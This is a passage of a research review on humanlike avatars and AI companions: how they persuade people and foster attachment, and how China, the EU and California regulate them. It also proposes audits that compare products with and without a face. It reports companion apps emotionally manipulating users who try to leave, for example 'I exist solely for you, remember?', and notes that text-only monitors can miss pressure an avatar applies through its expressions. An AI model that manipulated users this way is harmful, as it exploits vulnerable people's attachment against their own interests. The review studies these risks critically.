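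The study doesn't establish that the chatbot identified anyone's feelings correctly. The measurements always came with extra instructions, and the two together changed how the chatbot argued. With sensing, an average of 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% without it. As in the MIT experiment, the version that asked fewer questions was more persuasive. In a pilot, Wei and colleagues found that judges rarely saw the replies as adapted to emotion when the chatbot had only the instructions (15%), but nearly always did when it also had the data. But made-up data might have worked as well, which the researchers could have tested by giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate.

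The study also provides no evidence about faces, because Wei and colleagues deliberately left out an avatar. People's social reactions to one would have made the results harder to interpret. Their findings suggest that a system with hidden sensors may become more persuasive even if it has no face. They don't show whether adding a face would strengthen that effect or weaken it by making people suspicious. They also don't show whether a webcam, which picks up different signals from a headset, would work as well.

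A sensing system with a face can adapt its movements as well as its words. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee, in which a virtual agent became more persuasive by mimicking people without their noticing. That experiment tested the behavior of an agent that already had a body. To learn whether faces and sensing strengthen each other, researchers would need to vary both and include an avatar that responds to someone else's recorded signals. If that avatar persuaded people as well as one that responded to their own signals, sensing the person could not explain its success.

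## Does a face deepen attachment over time?

The persuasion experiments measured the effects of a face within a conversation or a few sessions. But people may talk to a companion app every day for years, and the concern is that they will come to need it. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, uses attachment theory to describe this. Psychologists first developed the theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. An attached person tries to stay close to someone, suffers when separated from them, turns to them for comfort and draws enough security from them to get on with the rest of life. People can also form such bonds with pets and objects, and the bonds often do them good.

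### When reliance becomes overreliance

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes healthy reliance on an AI for comfort from emotional overreliance, which is increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. Someone who overrelies might struggle to stop using the app, prefer it to human company or let it decide whether their feelings are justified. The definition doesn't set a threshold for how much comfort from an AI is too much.

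The taxonomy lists 14 behaviors that may indicate overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm to the user, to a particular relationship or to the user's wider social life. Five coders applied it to 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated. The table shows how many conversations contained each behavior.

| Behavior | Conversations (of 114) |
|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 |
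| Sharing private life | 35 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 16 |
| Deferring to it on emotional judgments | 13 |
| Catching emotions from it | 9 |
| Distress when it fails to play its role | 8 |
| Distress after a conflict with it | 6 |
| Claiming that only the AI can meet a need | 5 |
| Saying there is no need to talk to others | 5 |
| Feeling less alone | 4 |
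| Making it part of one's identity | 3 |
| Distress about the bond itself | 2 |
| Compulsive return | 1 |

At least one behavior appeared in 72 conversations (63%), and 12 (11%) contained a harm that the coders could link to the AI. The 63% doesn't measure how many users rely too much on a companion, because the two most common behaviors are ordinary ways of using one, and a user who asked an AI about its "life as a spy" counted as treating it as genuine. The behaviors closest to the definition, such as returning compulsively, were rare.

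These behaviors may be more common than they appear in transcripts, because a person who opens an app 40 times a day doesn't necessarily mention it. Only 63 people's records had usable timestamps, and half of those records covered about two and a half hours or less. Language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviors reasonably well, but they missed every case of compulsive return and of users saying they had no need to talk to others. A company looking for compulsive use would probably learn more from its usage logs than from transcripts.

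The link between overreliance and harm is also partly a result of how the categories are defined. Depending on the AI for comfort counts as an overreliance behavior, and dependency counts as a harm, so one remark can qualify as both. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare people who saw an animated figure with people who didn't, but other researchers could use the same categories to do so.

### Replika users and the loss of a companion

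Much of the research on attachment to AI concerns Replika, a companion app with a customizable figure. Hamada and Gu summarize interviews with 18 people who had befriended their Replikas. These users started out curious, and the relationship came to matter to them as they trusted the companion more and told it more about themselves. In another study, Replika users who saw the companion as humanlike and authentic interacted with it more intensely, which was linked to stronger attachment.

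That link doesn't show that a humanlike face causes attachment, since growing fond of a companion may also make it seem more human. Perceived humanness can also change without a face. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people credited language models with more mental capacities after watching a video of under five minutes that presented the models as companions.

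*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) includes two surveys of how attached users are to their Replika. In one, 101 users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. In the other, 120 users imagined losing various things forever. On a scale up to 100, they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than a favorite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). They expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favorite app as by losing Replika, so the mourning seems to be more than annoyance at losing a good product. The researchers recruited both groups from Replika's online communities, where devoted users probably gather.

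In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after an order from Italy's data protection regulator. Companions that had flirted now replied, "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The negative share of all posts rose by about 11 percentage points, but hardly changed over the same dates in 2022. Some users wrote of heartbreak and rejection. The company later let existing users return to the earlier version.

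The update changed how companions behaved, and users mourned them even though the app still offered a companion. This fits research the paper cites, which found that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by morality, personality and memory than by surface features. A useful comparison would be a redesign that changed a companion's face but not its conversation, because users' reactions would show how much the bond depended on the face.

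People also become attached to systems without a face. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes a study of 1,482 posts protesting OpenAI's decision to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment to the old model, which some users had named and regarded as a friend. According to the study, the main cause of the protest was that OpenAI had given users no choice about the switch.

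De Freitas reports that, in his team's later comparison of the two events, Replika's users reacted with more sadness and a stronger sense of loss. Replika has a visible figure, but its makers also sell it as a friend or partner, and the update removed sexual intimacy. The comparison therefore can't isolate the figure's effect. Hamada and Gu point out that the other studies of Replika can't isolate it either.

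Knowing that a companion is artificial doesn't prevent grief. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users told the researcher Jaime Banks that they understood their companions were not people but that their own feelings were real, Scientific American reports.

### Four weeks of text or voice

The closest controlled evidence on whether a more humanlike channel changes these outcomes comes from a trial of voice. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. In each group, some people had open-ended conversations, some discussed personal topics and the rest discussed impersonal ones. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the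 AI and problematic use.

Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. With roughly 327 people in each mode, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two modes. A large effect of voice over four weeks is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible. A richer channel did change how people and the chatbot talked, but it didn't detectably change how lonely or dependent people became.

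People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. If heavy use is harmful, a face could do harm by making people want to use the chatbot for longer.

An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), reported small advantages for voice after adjusting for how much people used the chatbot. That adjustment carries the same risk as adjusting for how interesting a conversation was, because the voice itself may have affected how much people used the chatbot. The revised version no longer reports these advantages as effects.

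The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one raised or lowered loneliness. It also didn't test a chatbot with a face. A face could matter more than a voice because users can see it smile when they arrive, or less if a good voice already provides most of the feeling of company.

### Companions that people can see

Animated companions have spread faster than research on them. Six months after xAI added animated characters to Grok, the hardware company Razer announced a desktop companion that appears as a 5.5-inch hologram. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed users of Grok's characters, or to have randomly assigned people to use the same companion with or without a figure for more than a few sessions.

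Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026), in *If I Can See You*, asked 17 people with close AI companions to imagine seeing those companions through mixed-reality glasses, which place digital figures in the wearer's surroundings. Twelve described their companion as a close friend and five as a romantic partner. For three weeks, participants recorded everyday moments when they might want their companion with them. The researchers then used AI to add the companion to photographs of the participants' bedrooms, kitchens and cars, and interviewed them about the images.

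Sixteen of the 17 participants expected a visible companion to feel more present and comforting, but some also found it intrusive. One woman was happy to text her companion from the bath but would never want its body in the room. A user of Ani, one of Grok's animated characters, thought a body might limit the companion to a few gestures such as "spinning, waving or basic moves", while a voice left him free to imagine the rest. Another participant didn't want a human figure and pictured her companion in the car as a ball of blue flame that pulsed as it talked.

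The participants also thought that a body could make people more emotionally dependent and more willing to reveal sensitive things. But they were judging pictures of a product they had never used, and people are often bad at predicting how they will feel after months with something new. The interviews do suggest that a face could weaken attachment for some people by replacing the companion they had imagined with one that someone else designed.

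A figure may matter more when it looks like something the user already loves. *Deco* (2026) tested companions modeled on users' cherished objects. It reports large gains in emotional bond and companionship, which it attributes more to the existing attachment than to the quality of the conversation. If so, an avatar that copies a dead relative or a former partner might, unlike a stranger's face, create a strong bond from the first day.

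Researchers led by Yow Wei Quin at the Singapore University of Technology and Design had 140 people aged 60 to 89 talk with Ami Chat, a voice chatbot with a cartoon avatar of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman. People were more inclined to use it if they felt confident with the technology, found the chatbot authentic and felt socially close to it. But those who saw it as more humanlike were less inclined to use it, according to Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026).

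The headline overstates the evidence. Everyone met the same cartoon avatar, so the finding concerns differences in how people saw it, not a choice between a companion that pretended to be human and one that didn't. If the researchers estimated all of these links together, as studies of this type usually do, the finding is also a comparison among people who found the chatbot equally authentic. For them, extra humanness may have felt like pretense. The study measured intentions after a trial of the chatbot, not attachment, and didn't test the chatbot without the avatar.

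By contrast, Replika users who saw their companion as more humanlike tended to be more attached to it. The Replika users had already chosen a humanlike companion and stayed with it, while the Singapore study also included people who might be put off by one. A humanlike design could lead fewer people to take up a companion and still deepen the attachment of those who do.

### Company and its costs

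Companions can comfort their users. De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to one relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, and better than watching YouTube. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not grow. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 18% had used a companion to practice social interactions and 12% for emotional or mental health support. Among Replika users in another study, 3% said it had helped keep them from suicide. These users' reports have no comparison group, but if even a few are right, the benefit is large. A companion may also direct people to human help. One chatbot in Nguyen's transcripts encouraged its user to see a therapist, though she replied that she couldn't afford one.

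Human contact may reduce loneliness more than chatbots do. 404 Media reports an experiment with new college students in which texting a random person significantly reduced loneliness and texting a chatbot did not. De Freitas notes that the human partners had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have helped. The same laboratory followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that those who used chatbots more were lonelier. As with the heavy users in the four-week trial, it is hard to tell whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Aalto University describes another study that found signs of both comfort and later distress, depending heavily on the circumstances.

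Nguyen and colleagues cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. She alleges that he had grown deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and given up offline activities.

Companies can also exploit attachment when a user tries to leave. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation at that point. One companion told its user, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described grabbing the user's wrist. In an experiment, such replies kept people talking longer. De Freitas argues that these replies make the AI seem distressed, so users stay to look after it as well as to get comfort themselves.

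A face seems most likely to add something when a user says goodbye. The features that De Freitas thinks make AI companions so easy to become attached to, such as constant availability and validation, don't require a face. But an animated companion could look hurt when its user leaves, and many people find a sad face harder to leave than a sad message. Under his theory, the tactics should also work better on people who are more attached. Nobody seems to have tested either idea with an avatar, although a single session could show whether a sad face delays a goodbye.

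### A trial that could settle the question

A trial to test whether a face deepens attachment would take months. Researchers could randomly assign people to use the same voice companion with no figure, with a still picture or with an animated face. A fourth group without a companion would show whether any version did more good than harm. A company whose assistant already comes with or without an avatar, as Meta's Muse does, could run most of this trial with its existing product.

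The trial should last at least six months. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 users of AI companions a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, the users' view of it had moved significantly closer to their view of their own companion. A relationship can therefore start to form within weeks, but its effects on friendships may take much longer to appear. Any change in how people behave toward the face, such as the growth in impression management that Vardoulakis reported, may also take much longer.

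App logs would show how often people used the companion. Short daily questions about whom they had seen would be more reliable than asking them to recall six months of social life. To measure distress when access ends, the researchers could pause the service for two weeks and compare people's mood before and during the pause. They should tell participants about the pause in advance and offer support. They would have little industry practice to draw on. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed how a companion relationship should end.

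The analysis would have to include people who had stopped using the app. Suppose that after six months, 60% of people with the face and 40% of those without it still use the companion. In both groups, those still using it average 5 on a distress scale during the pause, and everyone else averages 1. Comparing only current users would show no difference between the groups. Across everyone assigned to each version, average distress is 3.4 with the face and 2.6 without it, because the face kept more people attached.

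Detecting an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions would take about 400 people per group at the end of the study, and perhaps twice as many at the start. But averages could miss the people at most risk. In Nguyen's data, five conversations contained 61% of the user messages that showed signs of overreliance. The researchers should therefore decide in advance what counts as extreme use, such as more than three hours a day, and compare the share of people in each group who reach it. If a face doubled that share from 2% to 4%, reliably detecting the difference would take about 1,100 people per group.

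## What labels, design limits and audits can do

A label telling people they are talking to an AI keeps them from mistaking software for a person. Such labels have become more useful as avatars have become more realistic, since almost half of the unsuspecting participants in Tavus's study took Griffin for a human. But a label probably does less to reduce reliance, persuasion and attachment, because many people in studies of these effects already knew they were dealing with software. The MIT avatars of Thunberg and Watson influenced participants' choices even though the researchers had told them the avatars were simulations, and Soulmate's users grieved for companions they knew were artificial.

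### What a label changes

Labels that identify an avatar as software may also make people more open with a company that keeps everything they say. In USC's 2014 experiment, people feared judgment less when they thought software controlled the agent, whether or not a person really did.

The average effect is probably small, because a label changes the beliefs only of people who would otherwise have been mistaken. Suppose 48% of users would take an unlabeled agent for a human, and that learning the truth lowers their fear of judgment by 0.39 standard deviations, as in the USC experiment. Averaged over all users, the label would lower fear by

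0.48 × 0.39 ≈ 0.19 standard deviations.

An AI label should change very little in an app that people open to talk to an AI, because hardly anyone there thinks they are talking to a human. The label could make some people disclose less, since Warren-Smith and colleagues found that cues suggesting a human partner increased disclosure.

None of this justifies leaving the label out, because people who confide in software they take for a person have been misled. But users can't learn from the label who will see what they reveal, and they may wrongly infer from the word "AI" that nobody will. A better notice might read: "You are talking to AI software. We keep the video for 30 days, and our staff may watch it." EU data protection law already requires companies to tell people who receives their data, but companies usually put this in a privacy policy that few people read before they start talking.

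Some services also let an employee watch or take over a conversation. The label should change when a person joins, because the one shown at the start is no longer accurate.

### China's rules on emotional companions

China regulates the design of AI companions as well as their labels. Its Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on July 15, 2026. They cover AI services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating and offer the public sustained emotional interaction through text, images, sound or video.

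Article 8 bans companies from pandering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. It also bans emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests, and content that coaxes private information out of them. Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

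It is hard to prove what a company meant an avatar's face to do. A company that rewards its designers for longer conversations may end up with a face that fosters dependence, although nobody set out to create one. Records of product tests would help show intent. If a company tested both a hurt and a neutral expression for when users said goodbye, and kept the hurt one because people stayed longer, its aim would be fairly clear.

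Article 18 requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must add a prominent reminder, such as a pop-up, that the content comes from an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must also remind users how long they have been talking. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents the two-hour reminder as a duty toward users who show signs of dependence, but the rules apply it to all users.

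The two-hour rule suits someone who loses track of time in one long conversation, but it misses compulsive checking. A person who opens a companion app 40 times a day for five minutes spends 3 hours and 20 minutes with it and never gets a reminder. A reminder based on total daily use would reach this person.

The dependence pop-up seems poorly matched to the problem, because dependent users generally know that their companion is an AI. Providers will also struggle to identify these users. Suppose 2% of users are dependent, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 16 dependent people and 49 others, so about three in four pop-ups would go to people who aren't dependent. That error rate is tolerable for a brief reminder, but not for locking people out of a service.

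Article 19 fits the evidence better. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. This addresses the tactics for delaying exits that researchers found on all five companion platforms they audited. It is less clear whether the rule covers an avatar that says nothing but looks hurt when the user tries to leave.

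Providers must also give notice before ending a service, if they can. Replika's 2023 update would not have triggered this duty because it changed how the companions behaved without closing the app, though users can lose a companion through a redesign too.

Where other laws set no penalty, fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $30,000. The power to shut down a service is a far stronger threat to a large company. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026) reports that the major platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao have already announced they were suspending their customizable agents, including virtual romantic partners and recreations of the dead.

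### Avatars outside China's rules

China's measures apply according to the relationship a service offers, so they cover a text-only companion but not a photorealistic salesperson. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve sustained emotional interaction. A customer service avatar that became a daily confidant could therefore fall under the rules, but one that sells somebody an expensive phone contract in a short conversation almost certainly doesn't.

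This boundary makes sense for a law about dependence, which takes time to develop. But an emotional bond wasn't needed for the MIT avatars to influence product choices after a single conversation, or for Holbrook's robot to lead people to abandon correct answers within minutes.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), an article in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal on regulating these services more precisely, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin also criticize the measures for defining key concepts poorly, leaving it unclear which companies are responsible and using too simple a test of who is vulnerable. They would separate the duties of direct and indirect providers, which matters for avatars because one company often supplies the face and another runs the service. They would also consider users' mental condition. The measures give special protection to minors and older people, but a lonely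 or depressed 35-year-old may be at greater risk than a sociable 75-year-old.

A second set of Chinese rules would cover many of the avatars left out so far. In *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*, Tang (2026) describes a draft on "digital humans", virtual figures that simulate human appearance and have features such as a voice or personality. Interactive services would have to show a "digital human" label continuously, and nobody could use a recognizable person's likeness without consent. Digital Watch reports that the public consultation closed on May 6, 2026. In August, Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, was still calling for the rules to take effect.

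The draft's definition may leave a gap because it depends on human appearance. MIT's talking whale influenced choices about as much as the human figures did, and Meta's default avatar is a cartoon character. The consent rule would stop companies from using a celebrity's face without permission, but they could still generate an unfamiliar face that looks unusually trustworthy.

### EU and California law

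The EU's AI Act applies more widely. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has placed four transparency duties on companies, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain. All four can apply to a single avatar:

- Providers must design a system that interacts directly with people so that it informs them they are dealing with an AI.
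- Providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic sound, images, video and text.
- Companies that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it.
- Companies that show deepfakes, such as a convincing imitation of a real celebrity, must make clear that AI generated or altered them.

Systems on the market before August had until December 2, 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The marks help software trace a clip after someone has shared it, but they don't help a person during a video call, because the person can't see them.

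By the start of the first interaction, providers must clearly tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this would be "obvious" to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. A cartoon figure doesn't necessarily meet this test, because a human operator can speak through one, and users can't tell from the picture alone whether software is choosing the words. A realistic agent fails the test more clearly, unless its setting makes it plain that it is an AI.

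The duty to disclose emotion recognition addresses a different problem, hidden sensing. A notice might weaken the sensing's effect as well as inform people, because the chatbot's persuasive advantage in the experiment by Wei and colleagues shrank once people knew about the sensing. Under the Act, the duty applies only to software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't cover a system that guesses a user's mood from typed words.

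Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Regulators don't need to show that the company meant to distort behavior if its system had that effect.

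Most of the effects in the experiments, such as choosing shampoo with less packaging, would fall below this threshold of significant harm. An avatar that sold unsuitable pensions to retired people would be a stronger case, but a regulator would still have to show that the customers would have decided differently without the manipulative technique. A single customer's conversation can hardly prove that, though a randomized comparison could at least show how many more people bought the pension when the avatar was present.

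The Act also treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk, which brings much stricter duties. According to Cooley, an amending regulation in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties for recruitment software to December 2027. In the meantime, an avatar that interviews applicants is subject to the transparency duties and the bans, including the ban on inferring emotions from biometric data at work, which has exceptions for medical and safety purposes.

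California became the first American state to pass a law resembling China's, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. As enacted, it covers chatbots that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Operators must clearly state that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators must publish a protocol for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue.

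The table shows which rules would apply to four kinds of system if a company offered them to the public in each place.

| System | China's July 2026 measures | EU duty to identify an AI | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion with an animated face | Yes | Yes, unless obvious | Yes |
| Companion that only sends text | Yes | Yes, unless obvious | Yes |
| Sales avatar with no lasting bond | No | Yes, unless obvious | No |
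| Avatar that interviews job applicants | No | Yes, unless obvious | No |

Of these three rules, only the EU's would cover a sales avatar, and it only requires a notice. A sales avatar in California or China may still have to follow other laws, such as consumer protection laws.

### Limits on what the face does

Designers could reduce some risks without removing the face, most simply by hiding it at particular moments. Since people in Lind's experiment generally disclosed more to a voice alone, a clinic could keep its avatar for the greeting and open-ended questions, then switch to voice or a plain form to ask about drugs. A shop could hide its avatar while a customer confirms a purchase. Nobody seems to have tested whether a face's influence fades once the face is off the screen, so these changes would need a trial too.

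A company could also forbid hurt expressions when a user declines an upgrade or says goodbye, and allow doubtful ones only when there is reason to doubt the system's answer. Such rules are easier to check than a ban on fostering dependence, because an inspector can watch the avatar's face.

Rules that cover only faces would not limit other humanlike cues, however. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which found that humanlike cues in text-based agents had a small positive effect on people's social responses, including trust and behavior. A company that had to make its avatar less expressive could give it warmer language instead.

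### An audit of a persuasive avatar

China's safety assessments are the nearest thing to an audit in these laws. Companion providers must do one when they launch a service or add a related feature, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The assessment includes training data, hours of use, complaints and responses to emergencies. It doesn't require a comparison with the same service without a face, so it can't show what effect the face has.

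An audit could make that comparison. The auditor would take the product as sold, with its usual avatar and instructions, and randomly assign people to use it with the face, with voice only or as text. Everyone would get the same label. Comparing the face group with the voice group would show what the face adds, while comparing it with the text group would show the effect of face and voice together. After using the product, participants would complete several tests.

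| Test | What participants do | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Answer 20 questions before and after hearing advice, which is wrong on 5 | Shares of right and wrong advice accepted |
| Sensitive questions | Answer personal questions, including one the auditor can check | Honesty, and private facts the task didn't require |
| Choices | Keep a cash bonus or spend it on something the avatar promotes | Share who spend it |
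| Leaving | End the conversation at a set time | Seconds until they leave |

The auditor would script the wrong answers so that they are the same in every version, and would choose subjects where a mistake does no harm. Participants should learn afterward which answers were wrong. For a sensitive question with a known answer, the auditor could first give everybody a short quiz and ask them not to look anything up. The quiz page would record who switched to another window, and the agent would later ask participants whether they had cheated. Comparing their answers with the record would measure honesty, whereas most of the disclosure studies could only count admissions. Participants should make their choices on a plain screen, as with Deskmate's questionnaires.

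The auditor could also test the notice about who sees the record. The auditor would truthfully tell half of the people in each version that only software processes their answers, and the other half that employees may read them. If people reveal much less in the second group, the ordinary AI label probably gives users a false sense of privacy.

The number of participants depends on how small an effect the auditor wants to find. Suppose people accept 40% of wrong advice from the voice and 50% from the face. To detect that difference in four audits out of five, the auditor needs about

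7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

independent decisions per version, where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for this level of reliability. Each person makes five such decisions, but the five are not independent, because some people are more trusting than others. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the auditor needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many. That is about 690 decisions, or 140 people per version.

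An audit of this size that found no difference would not prove the face harmless. Even if both groups accepted exactly 40% of the wrong advice, the true increase could still be as large as about 7 percentage points. If finding no difference were enough to pass, a company would have an incentive to run a small audit and report that it had found none. The auditor should set a limit in advance, such as 5 points, and pass the product only if the results rule out a larger increase. If the face has no effect, reliably ruling out an increase above 5 points takes about 540 people per version.

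Auditors also need to test the avatars that users get. If people can choose among avatars, the audit should include the default and the most popular ones. The company should record which version it submitted and repeat the audit after a major change to the face, voice or language model. The company should not be able to recognize the test accounts, because it could make the avatar behave better for them.

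### What transcripts miss

Regulators and companies usually review conversations as text, but a transcript would be the same whether an avatar looked curious, skeptical or wounded when it asked "Are you sure?" It would also omit the rising pitch that helped students in Carter's submarine experiment recognize wrong advice.

How these systems work also limits what a text audit can catch. In a cascade, a monitor that reads only the language model's text could approve every sentence even if the animation program made the avatar look disappointed whenever a customer refused to buy. In a merged system such as Griffin, a written transcript leaves out much of what the model generated.

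An auditor therefore needs the sound and picture as the user received them, with precise times. Four other kinds of record would help to explain them:

- the instructions sent to the animation program, including expression, intensity and direction of gaze
- pauses, interruptions and response times
- anything the system inferred about the user's mood, and whether it used the inference
- what the user did next, such as accepting advice, paying or leaving

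With these records, the auditor could compare the avatar's expressions after a customer refuses to buy with its expressions after other replies. If it looks sad after 60% of refusals and 5% of other replies, it is probably putting pressure on customers, even if its words are polite. Human raters could judge whether the avatar looks sad by watching clips with the sound off, without knowing what the customer had just said.

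Storage need not be a serious obstacle to auditing cascades. If the animation program describes the face with 52 numbers, 30 times a second, at two bytes each, an hour takes up about 11 megabytes, compared with 450 for video at one megabit per second. An auditor with the same version of the software could recreate the face from those numbers. A merged system may have no such numbers to save, in which case the company would have to keep the video.

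### Costs of the safeguards

Recording the avatar is much less intrusive than recording the user, but some forms of influence can't be detected from the avatar alone. For example, an agent that copies its user's head movements looks normal unless the auditor can also see the user. Companies could record only the avatar in ordinary use, and record both sides in audits with consenting, paid participants. China's measures similarly protect users' privacy by letting them delete their interaction data and generally forbidding providers to share it without consent.

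Safeguards for users in distress create a harder conflict. Under China's measures, providers must contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user appears to be at risk of suicide. This could save lives, but people might stop telling a companion about suicidal thoughts if they know it may call their family. American soldiers, for example, reported fewer symptoms on a health form that went into their official record. Providers should still explain the rule, since hiding it would mislead people about who learns what they say. Researchers could study whether the explanation should come at the start or only when the conversation turns to suicide.

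Restrictions can also take something useful away from people. Yang describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun who talks to a smart speaker every day and values its patience when she forgets things and repeats a question. Her speaker has only a voice, so her story doesn't show that older people need a face. But some people might need one, including those who read poorly or find a form intimidating. For them, an option to turn the face off seems better than a ban, provided the service works equally well with or without it.

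A broad rule against persuasive faces would also restrict honest uses, such as an avatar that encourages people to check their skin for cancer. Companies may also go further than the law requires. The Chinese platforms suspended all customizable agents, presumably including some that users had built as tutors or language partners rather than romantic partners.

An audit that tests three versions with 540 people each, at $15 a person, would cost about $24,000 in payments to participants, plus the auditor's fee. That is a small sum for a company with millions of users but a large one for a hospital trying out an avatar on one ward. Regulators could require full audits only above a certain number of users, as China does for some of its safety assessments. But a small service that gives medical or financial advice can do serious harm, so it should at least have to test how often its users accept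 wrong answers.
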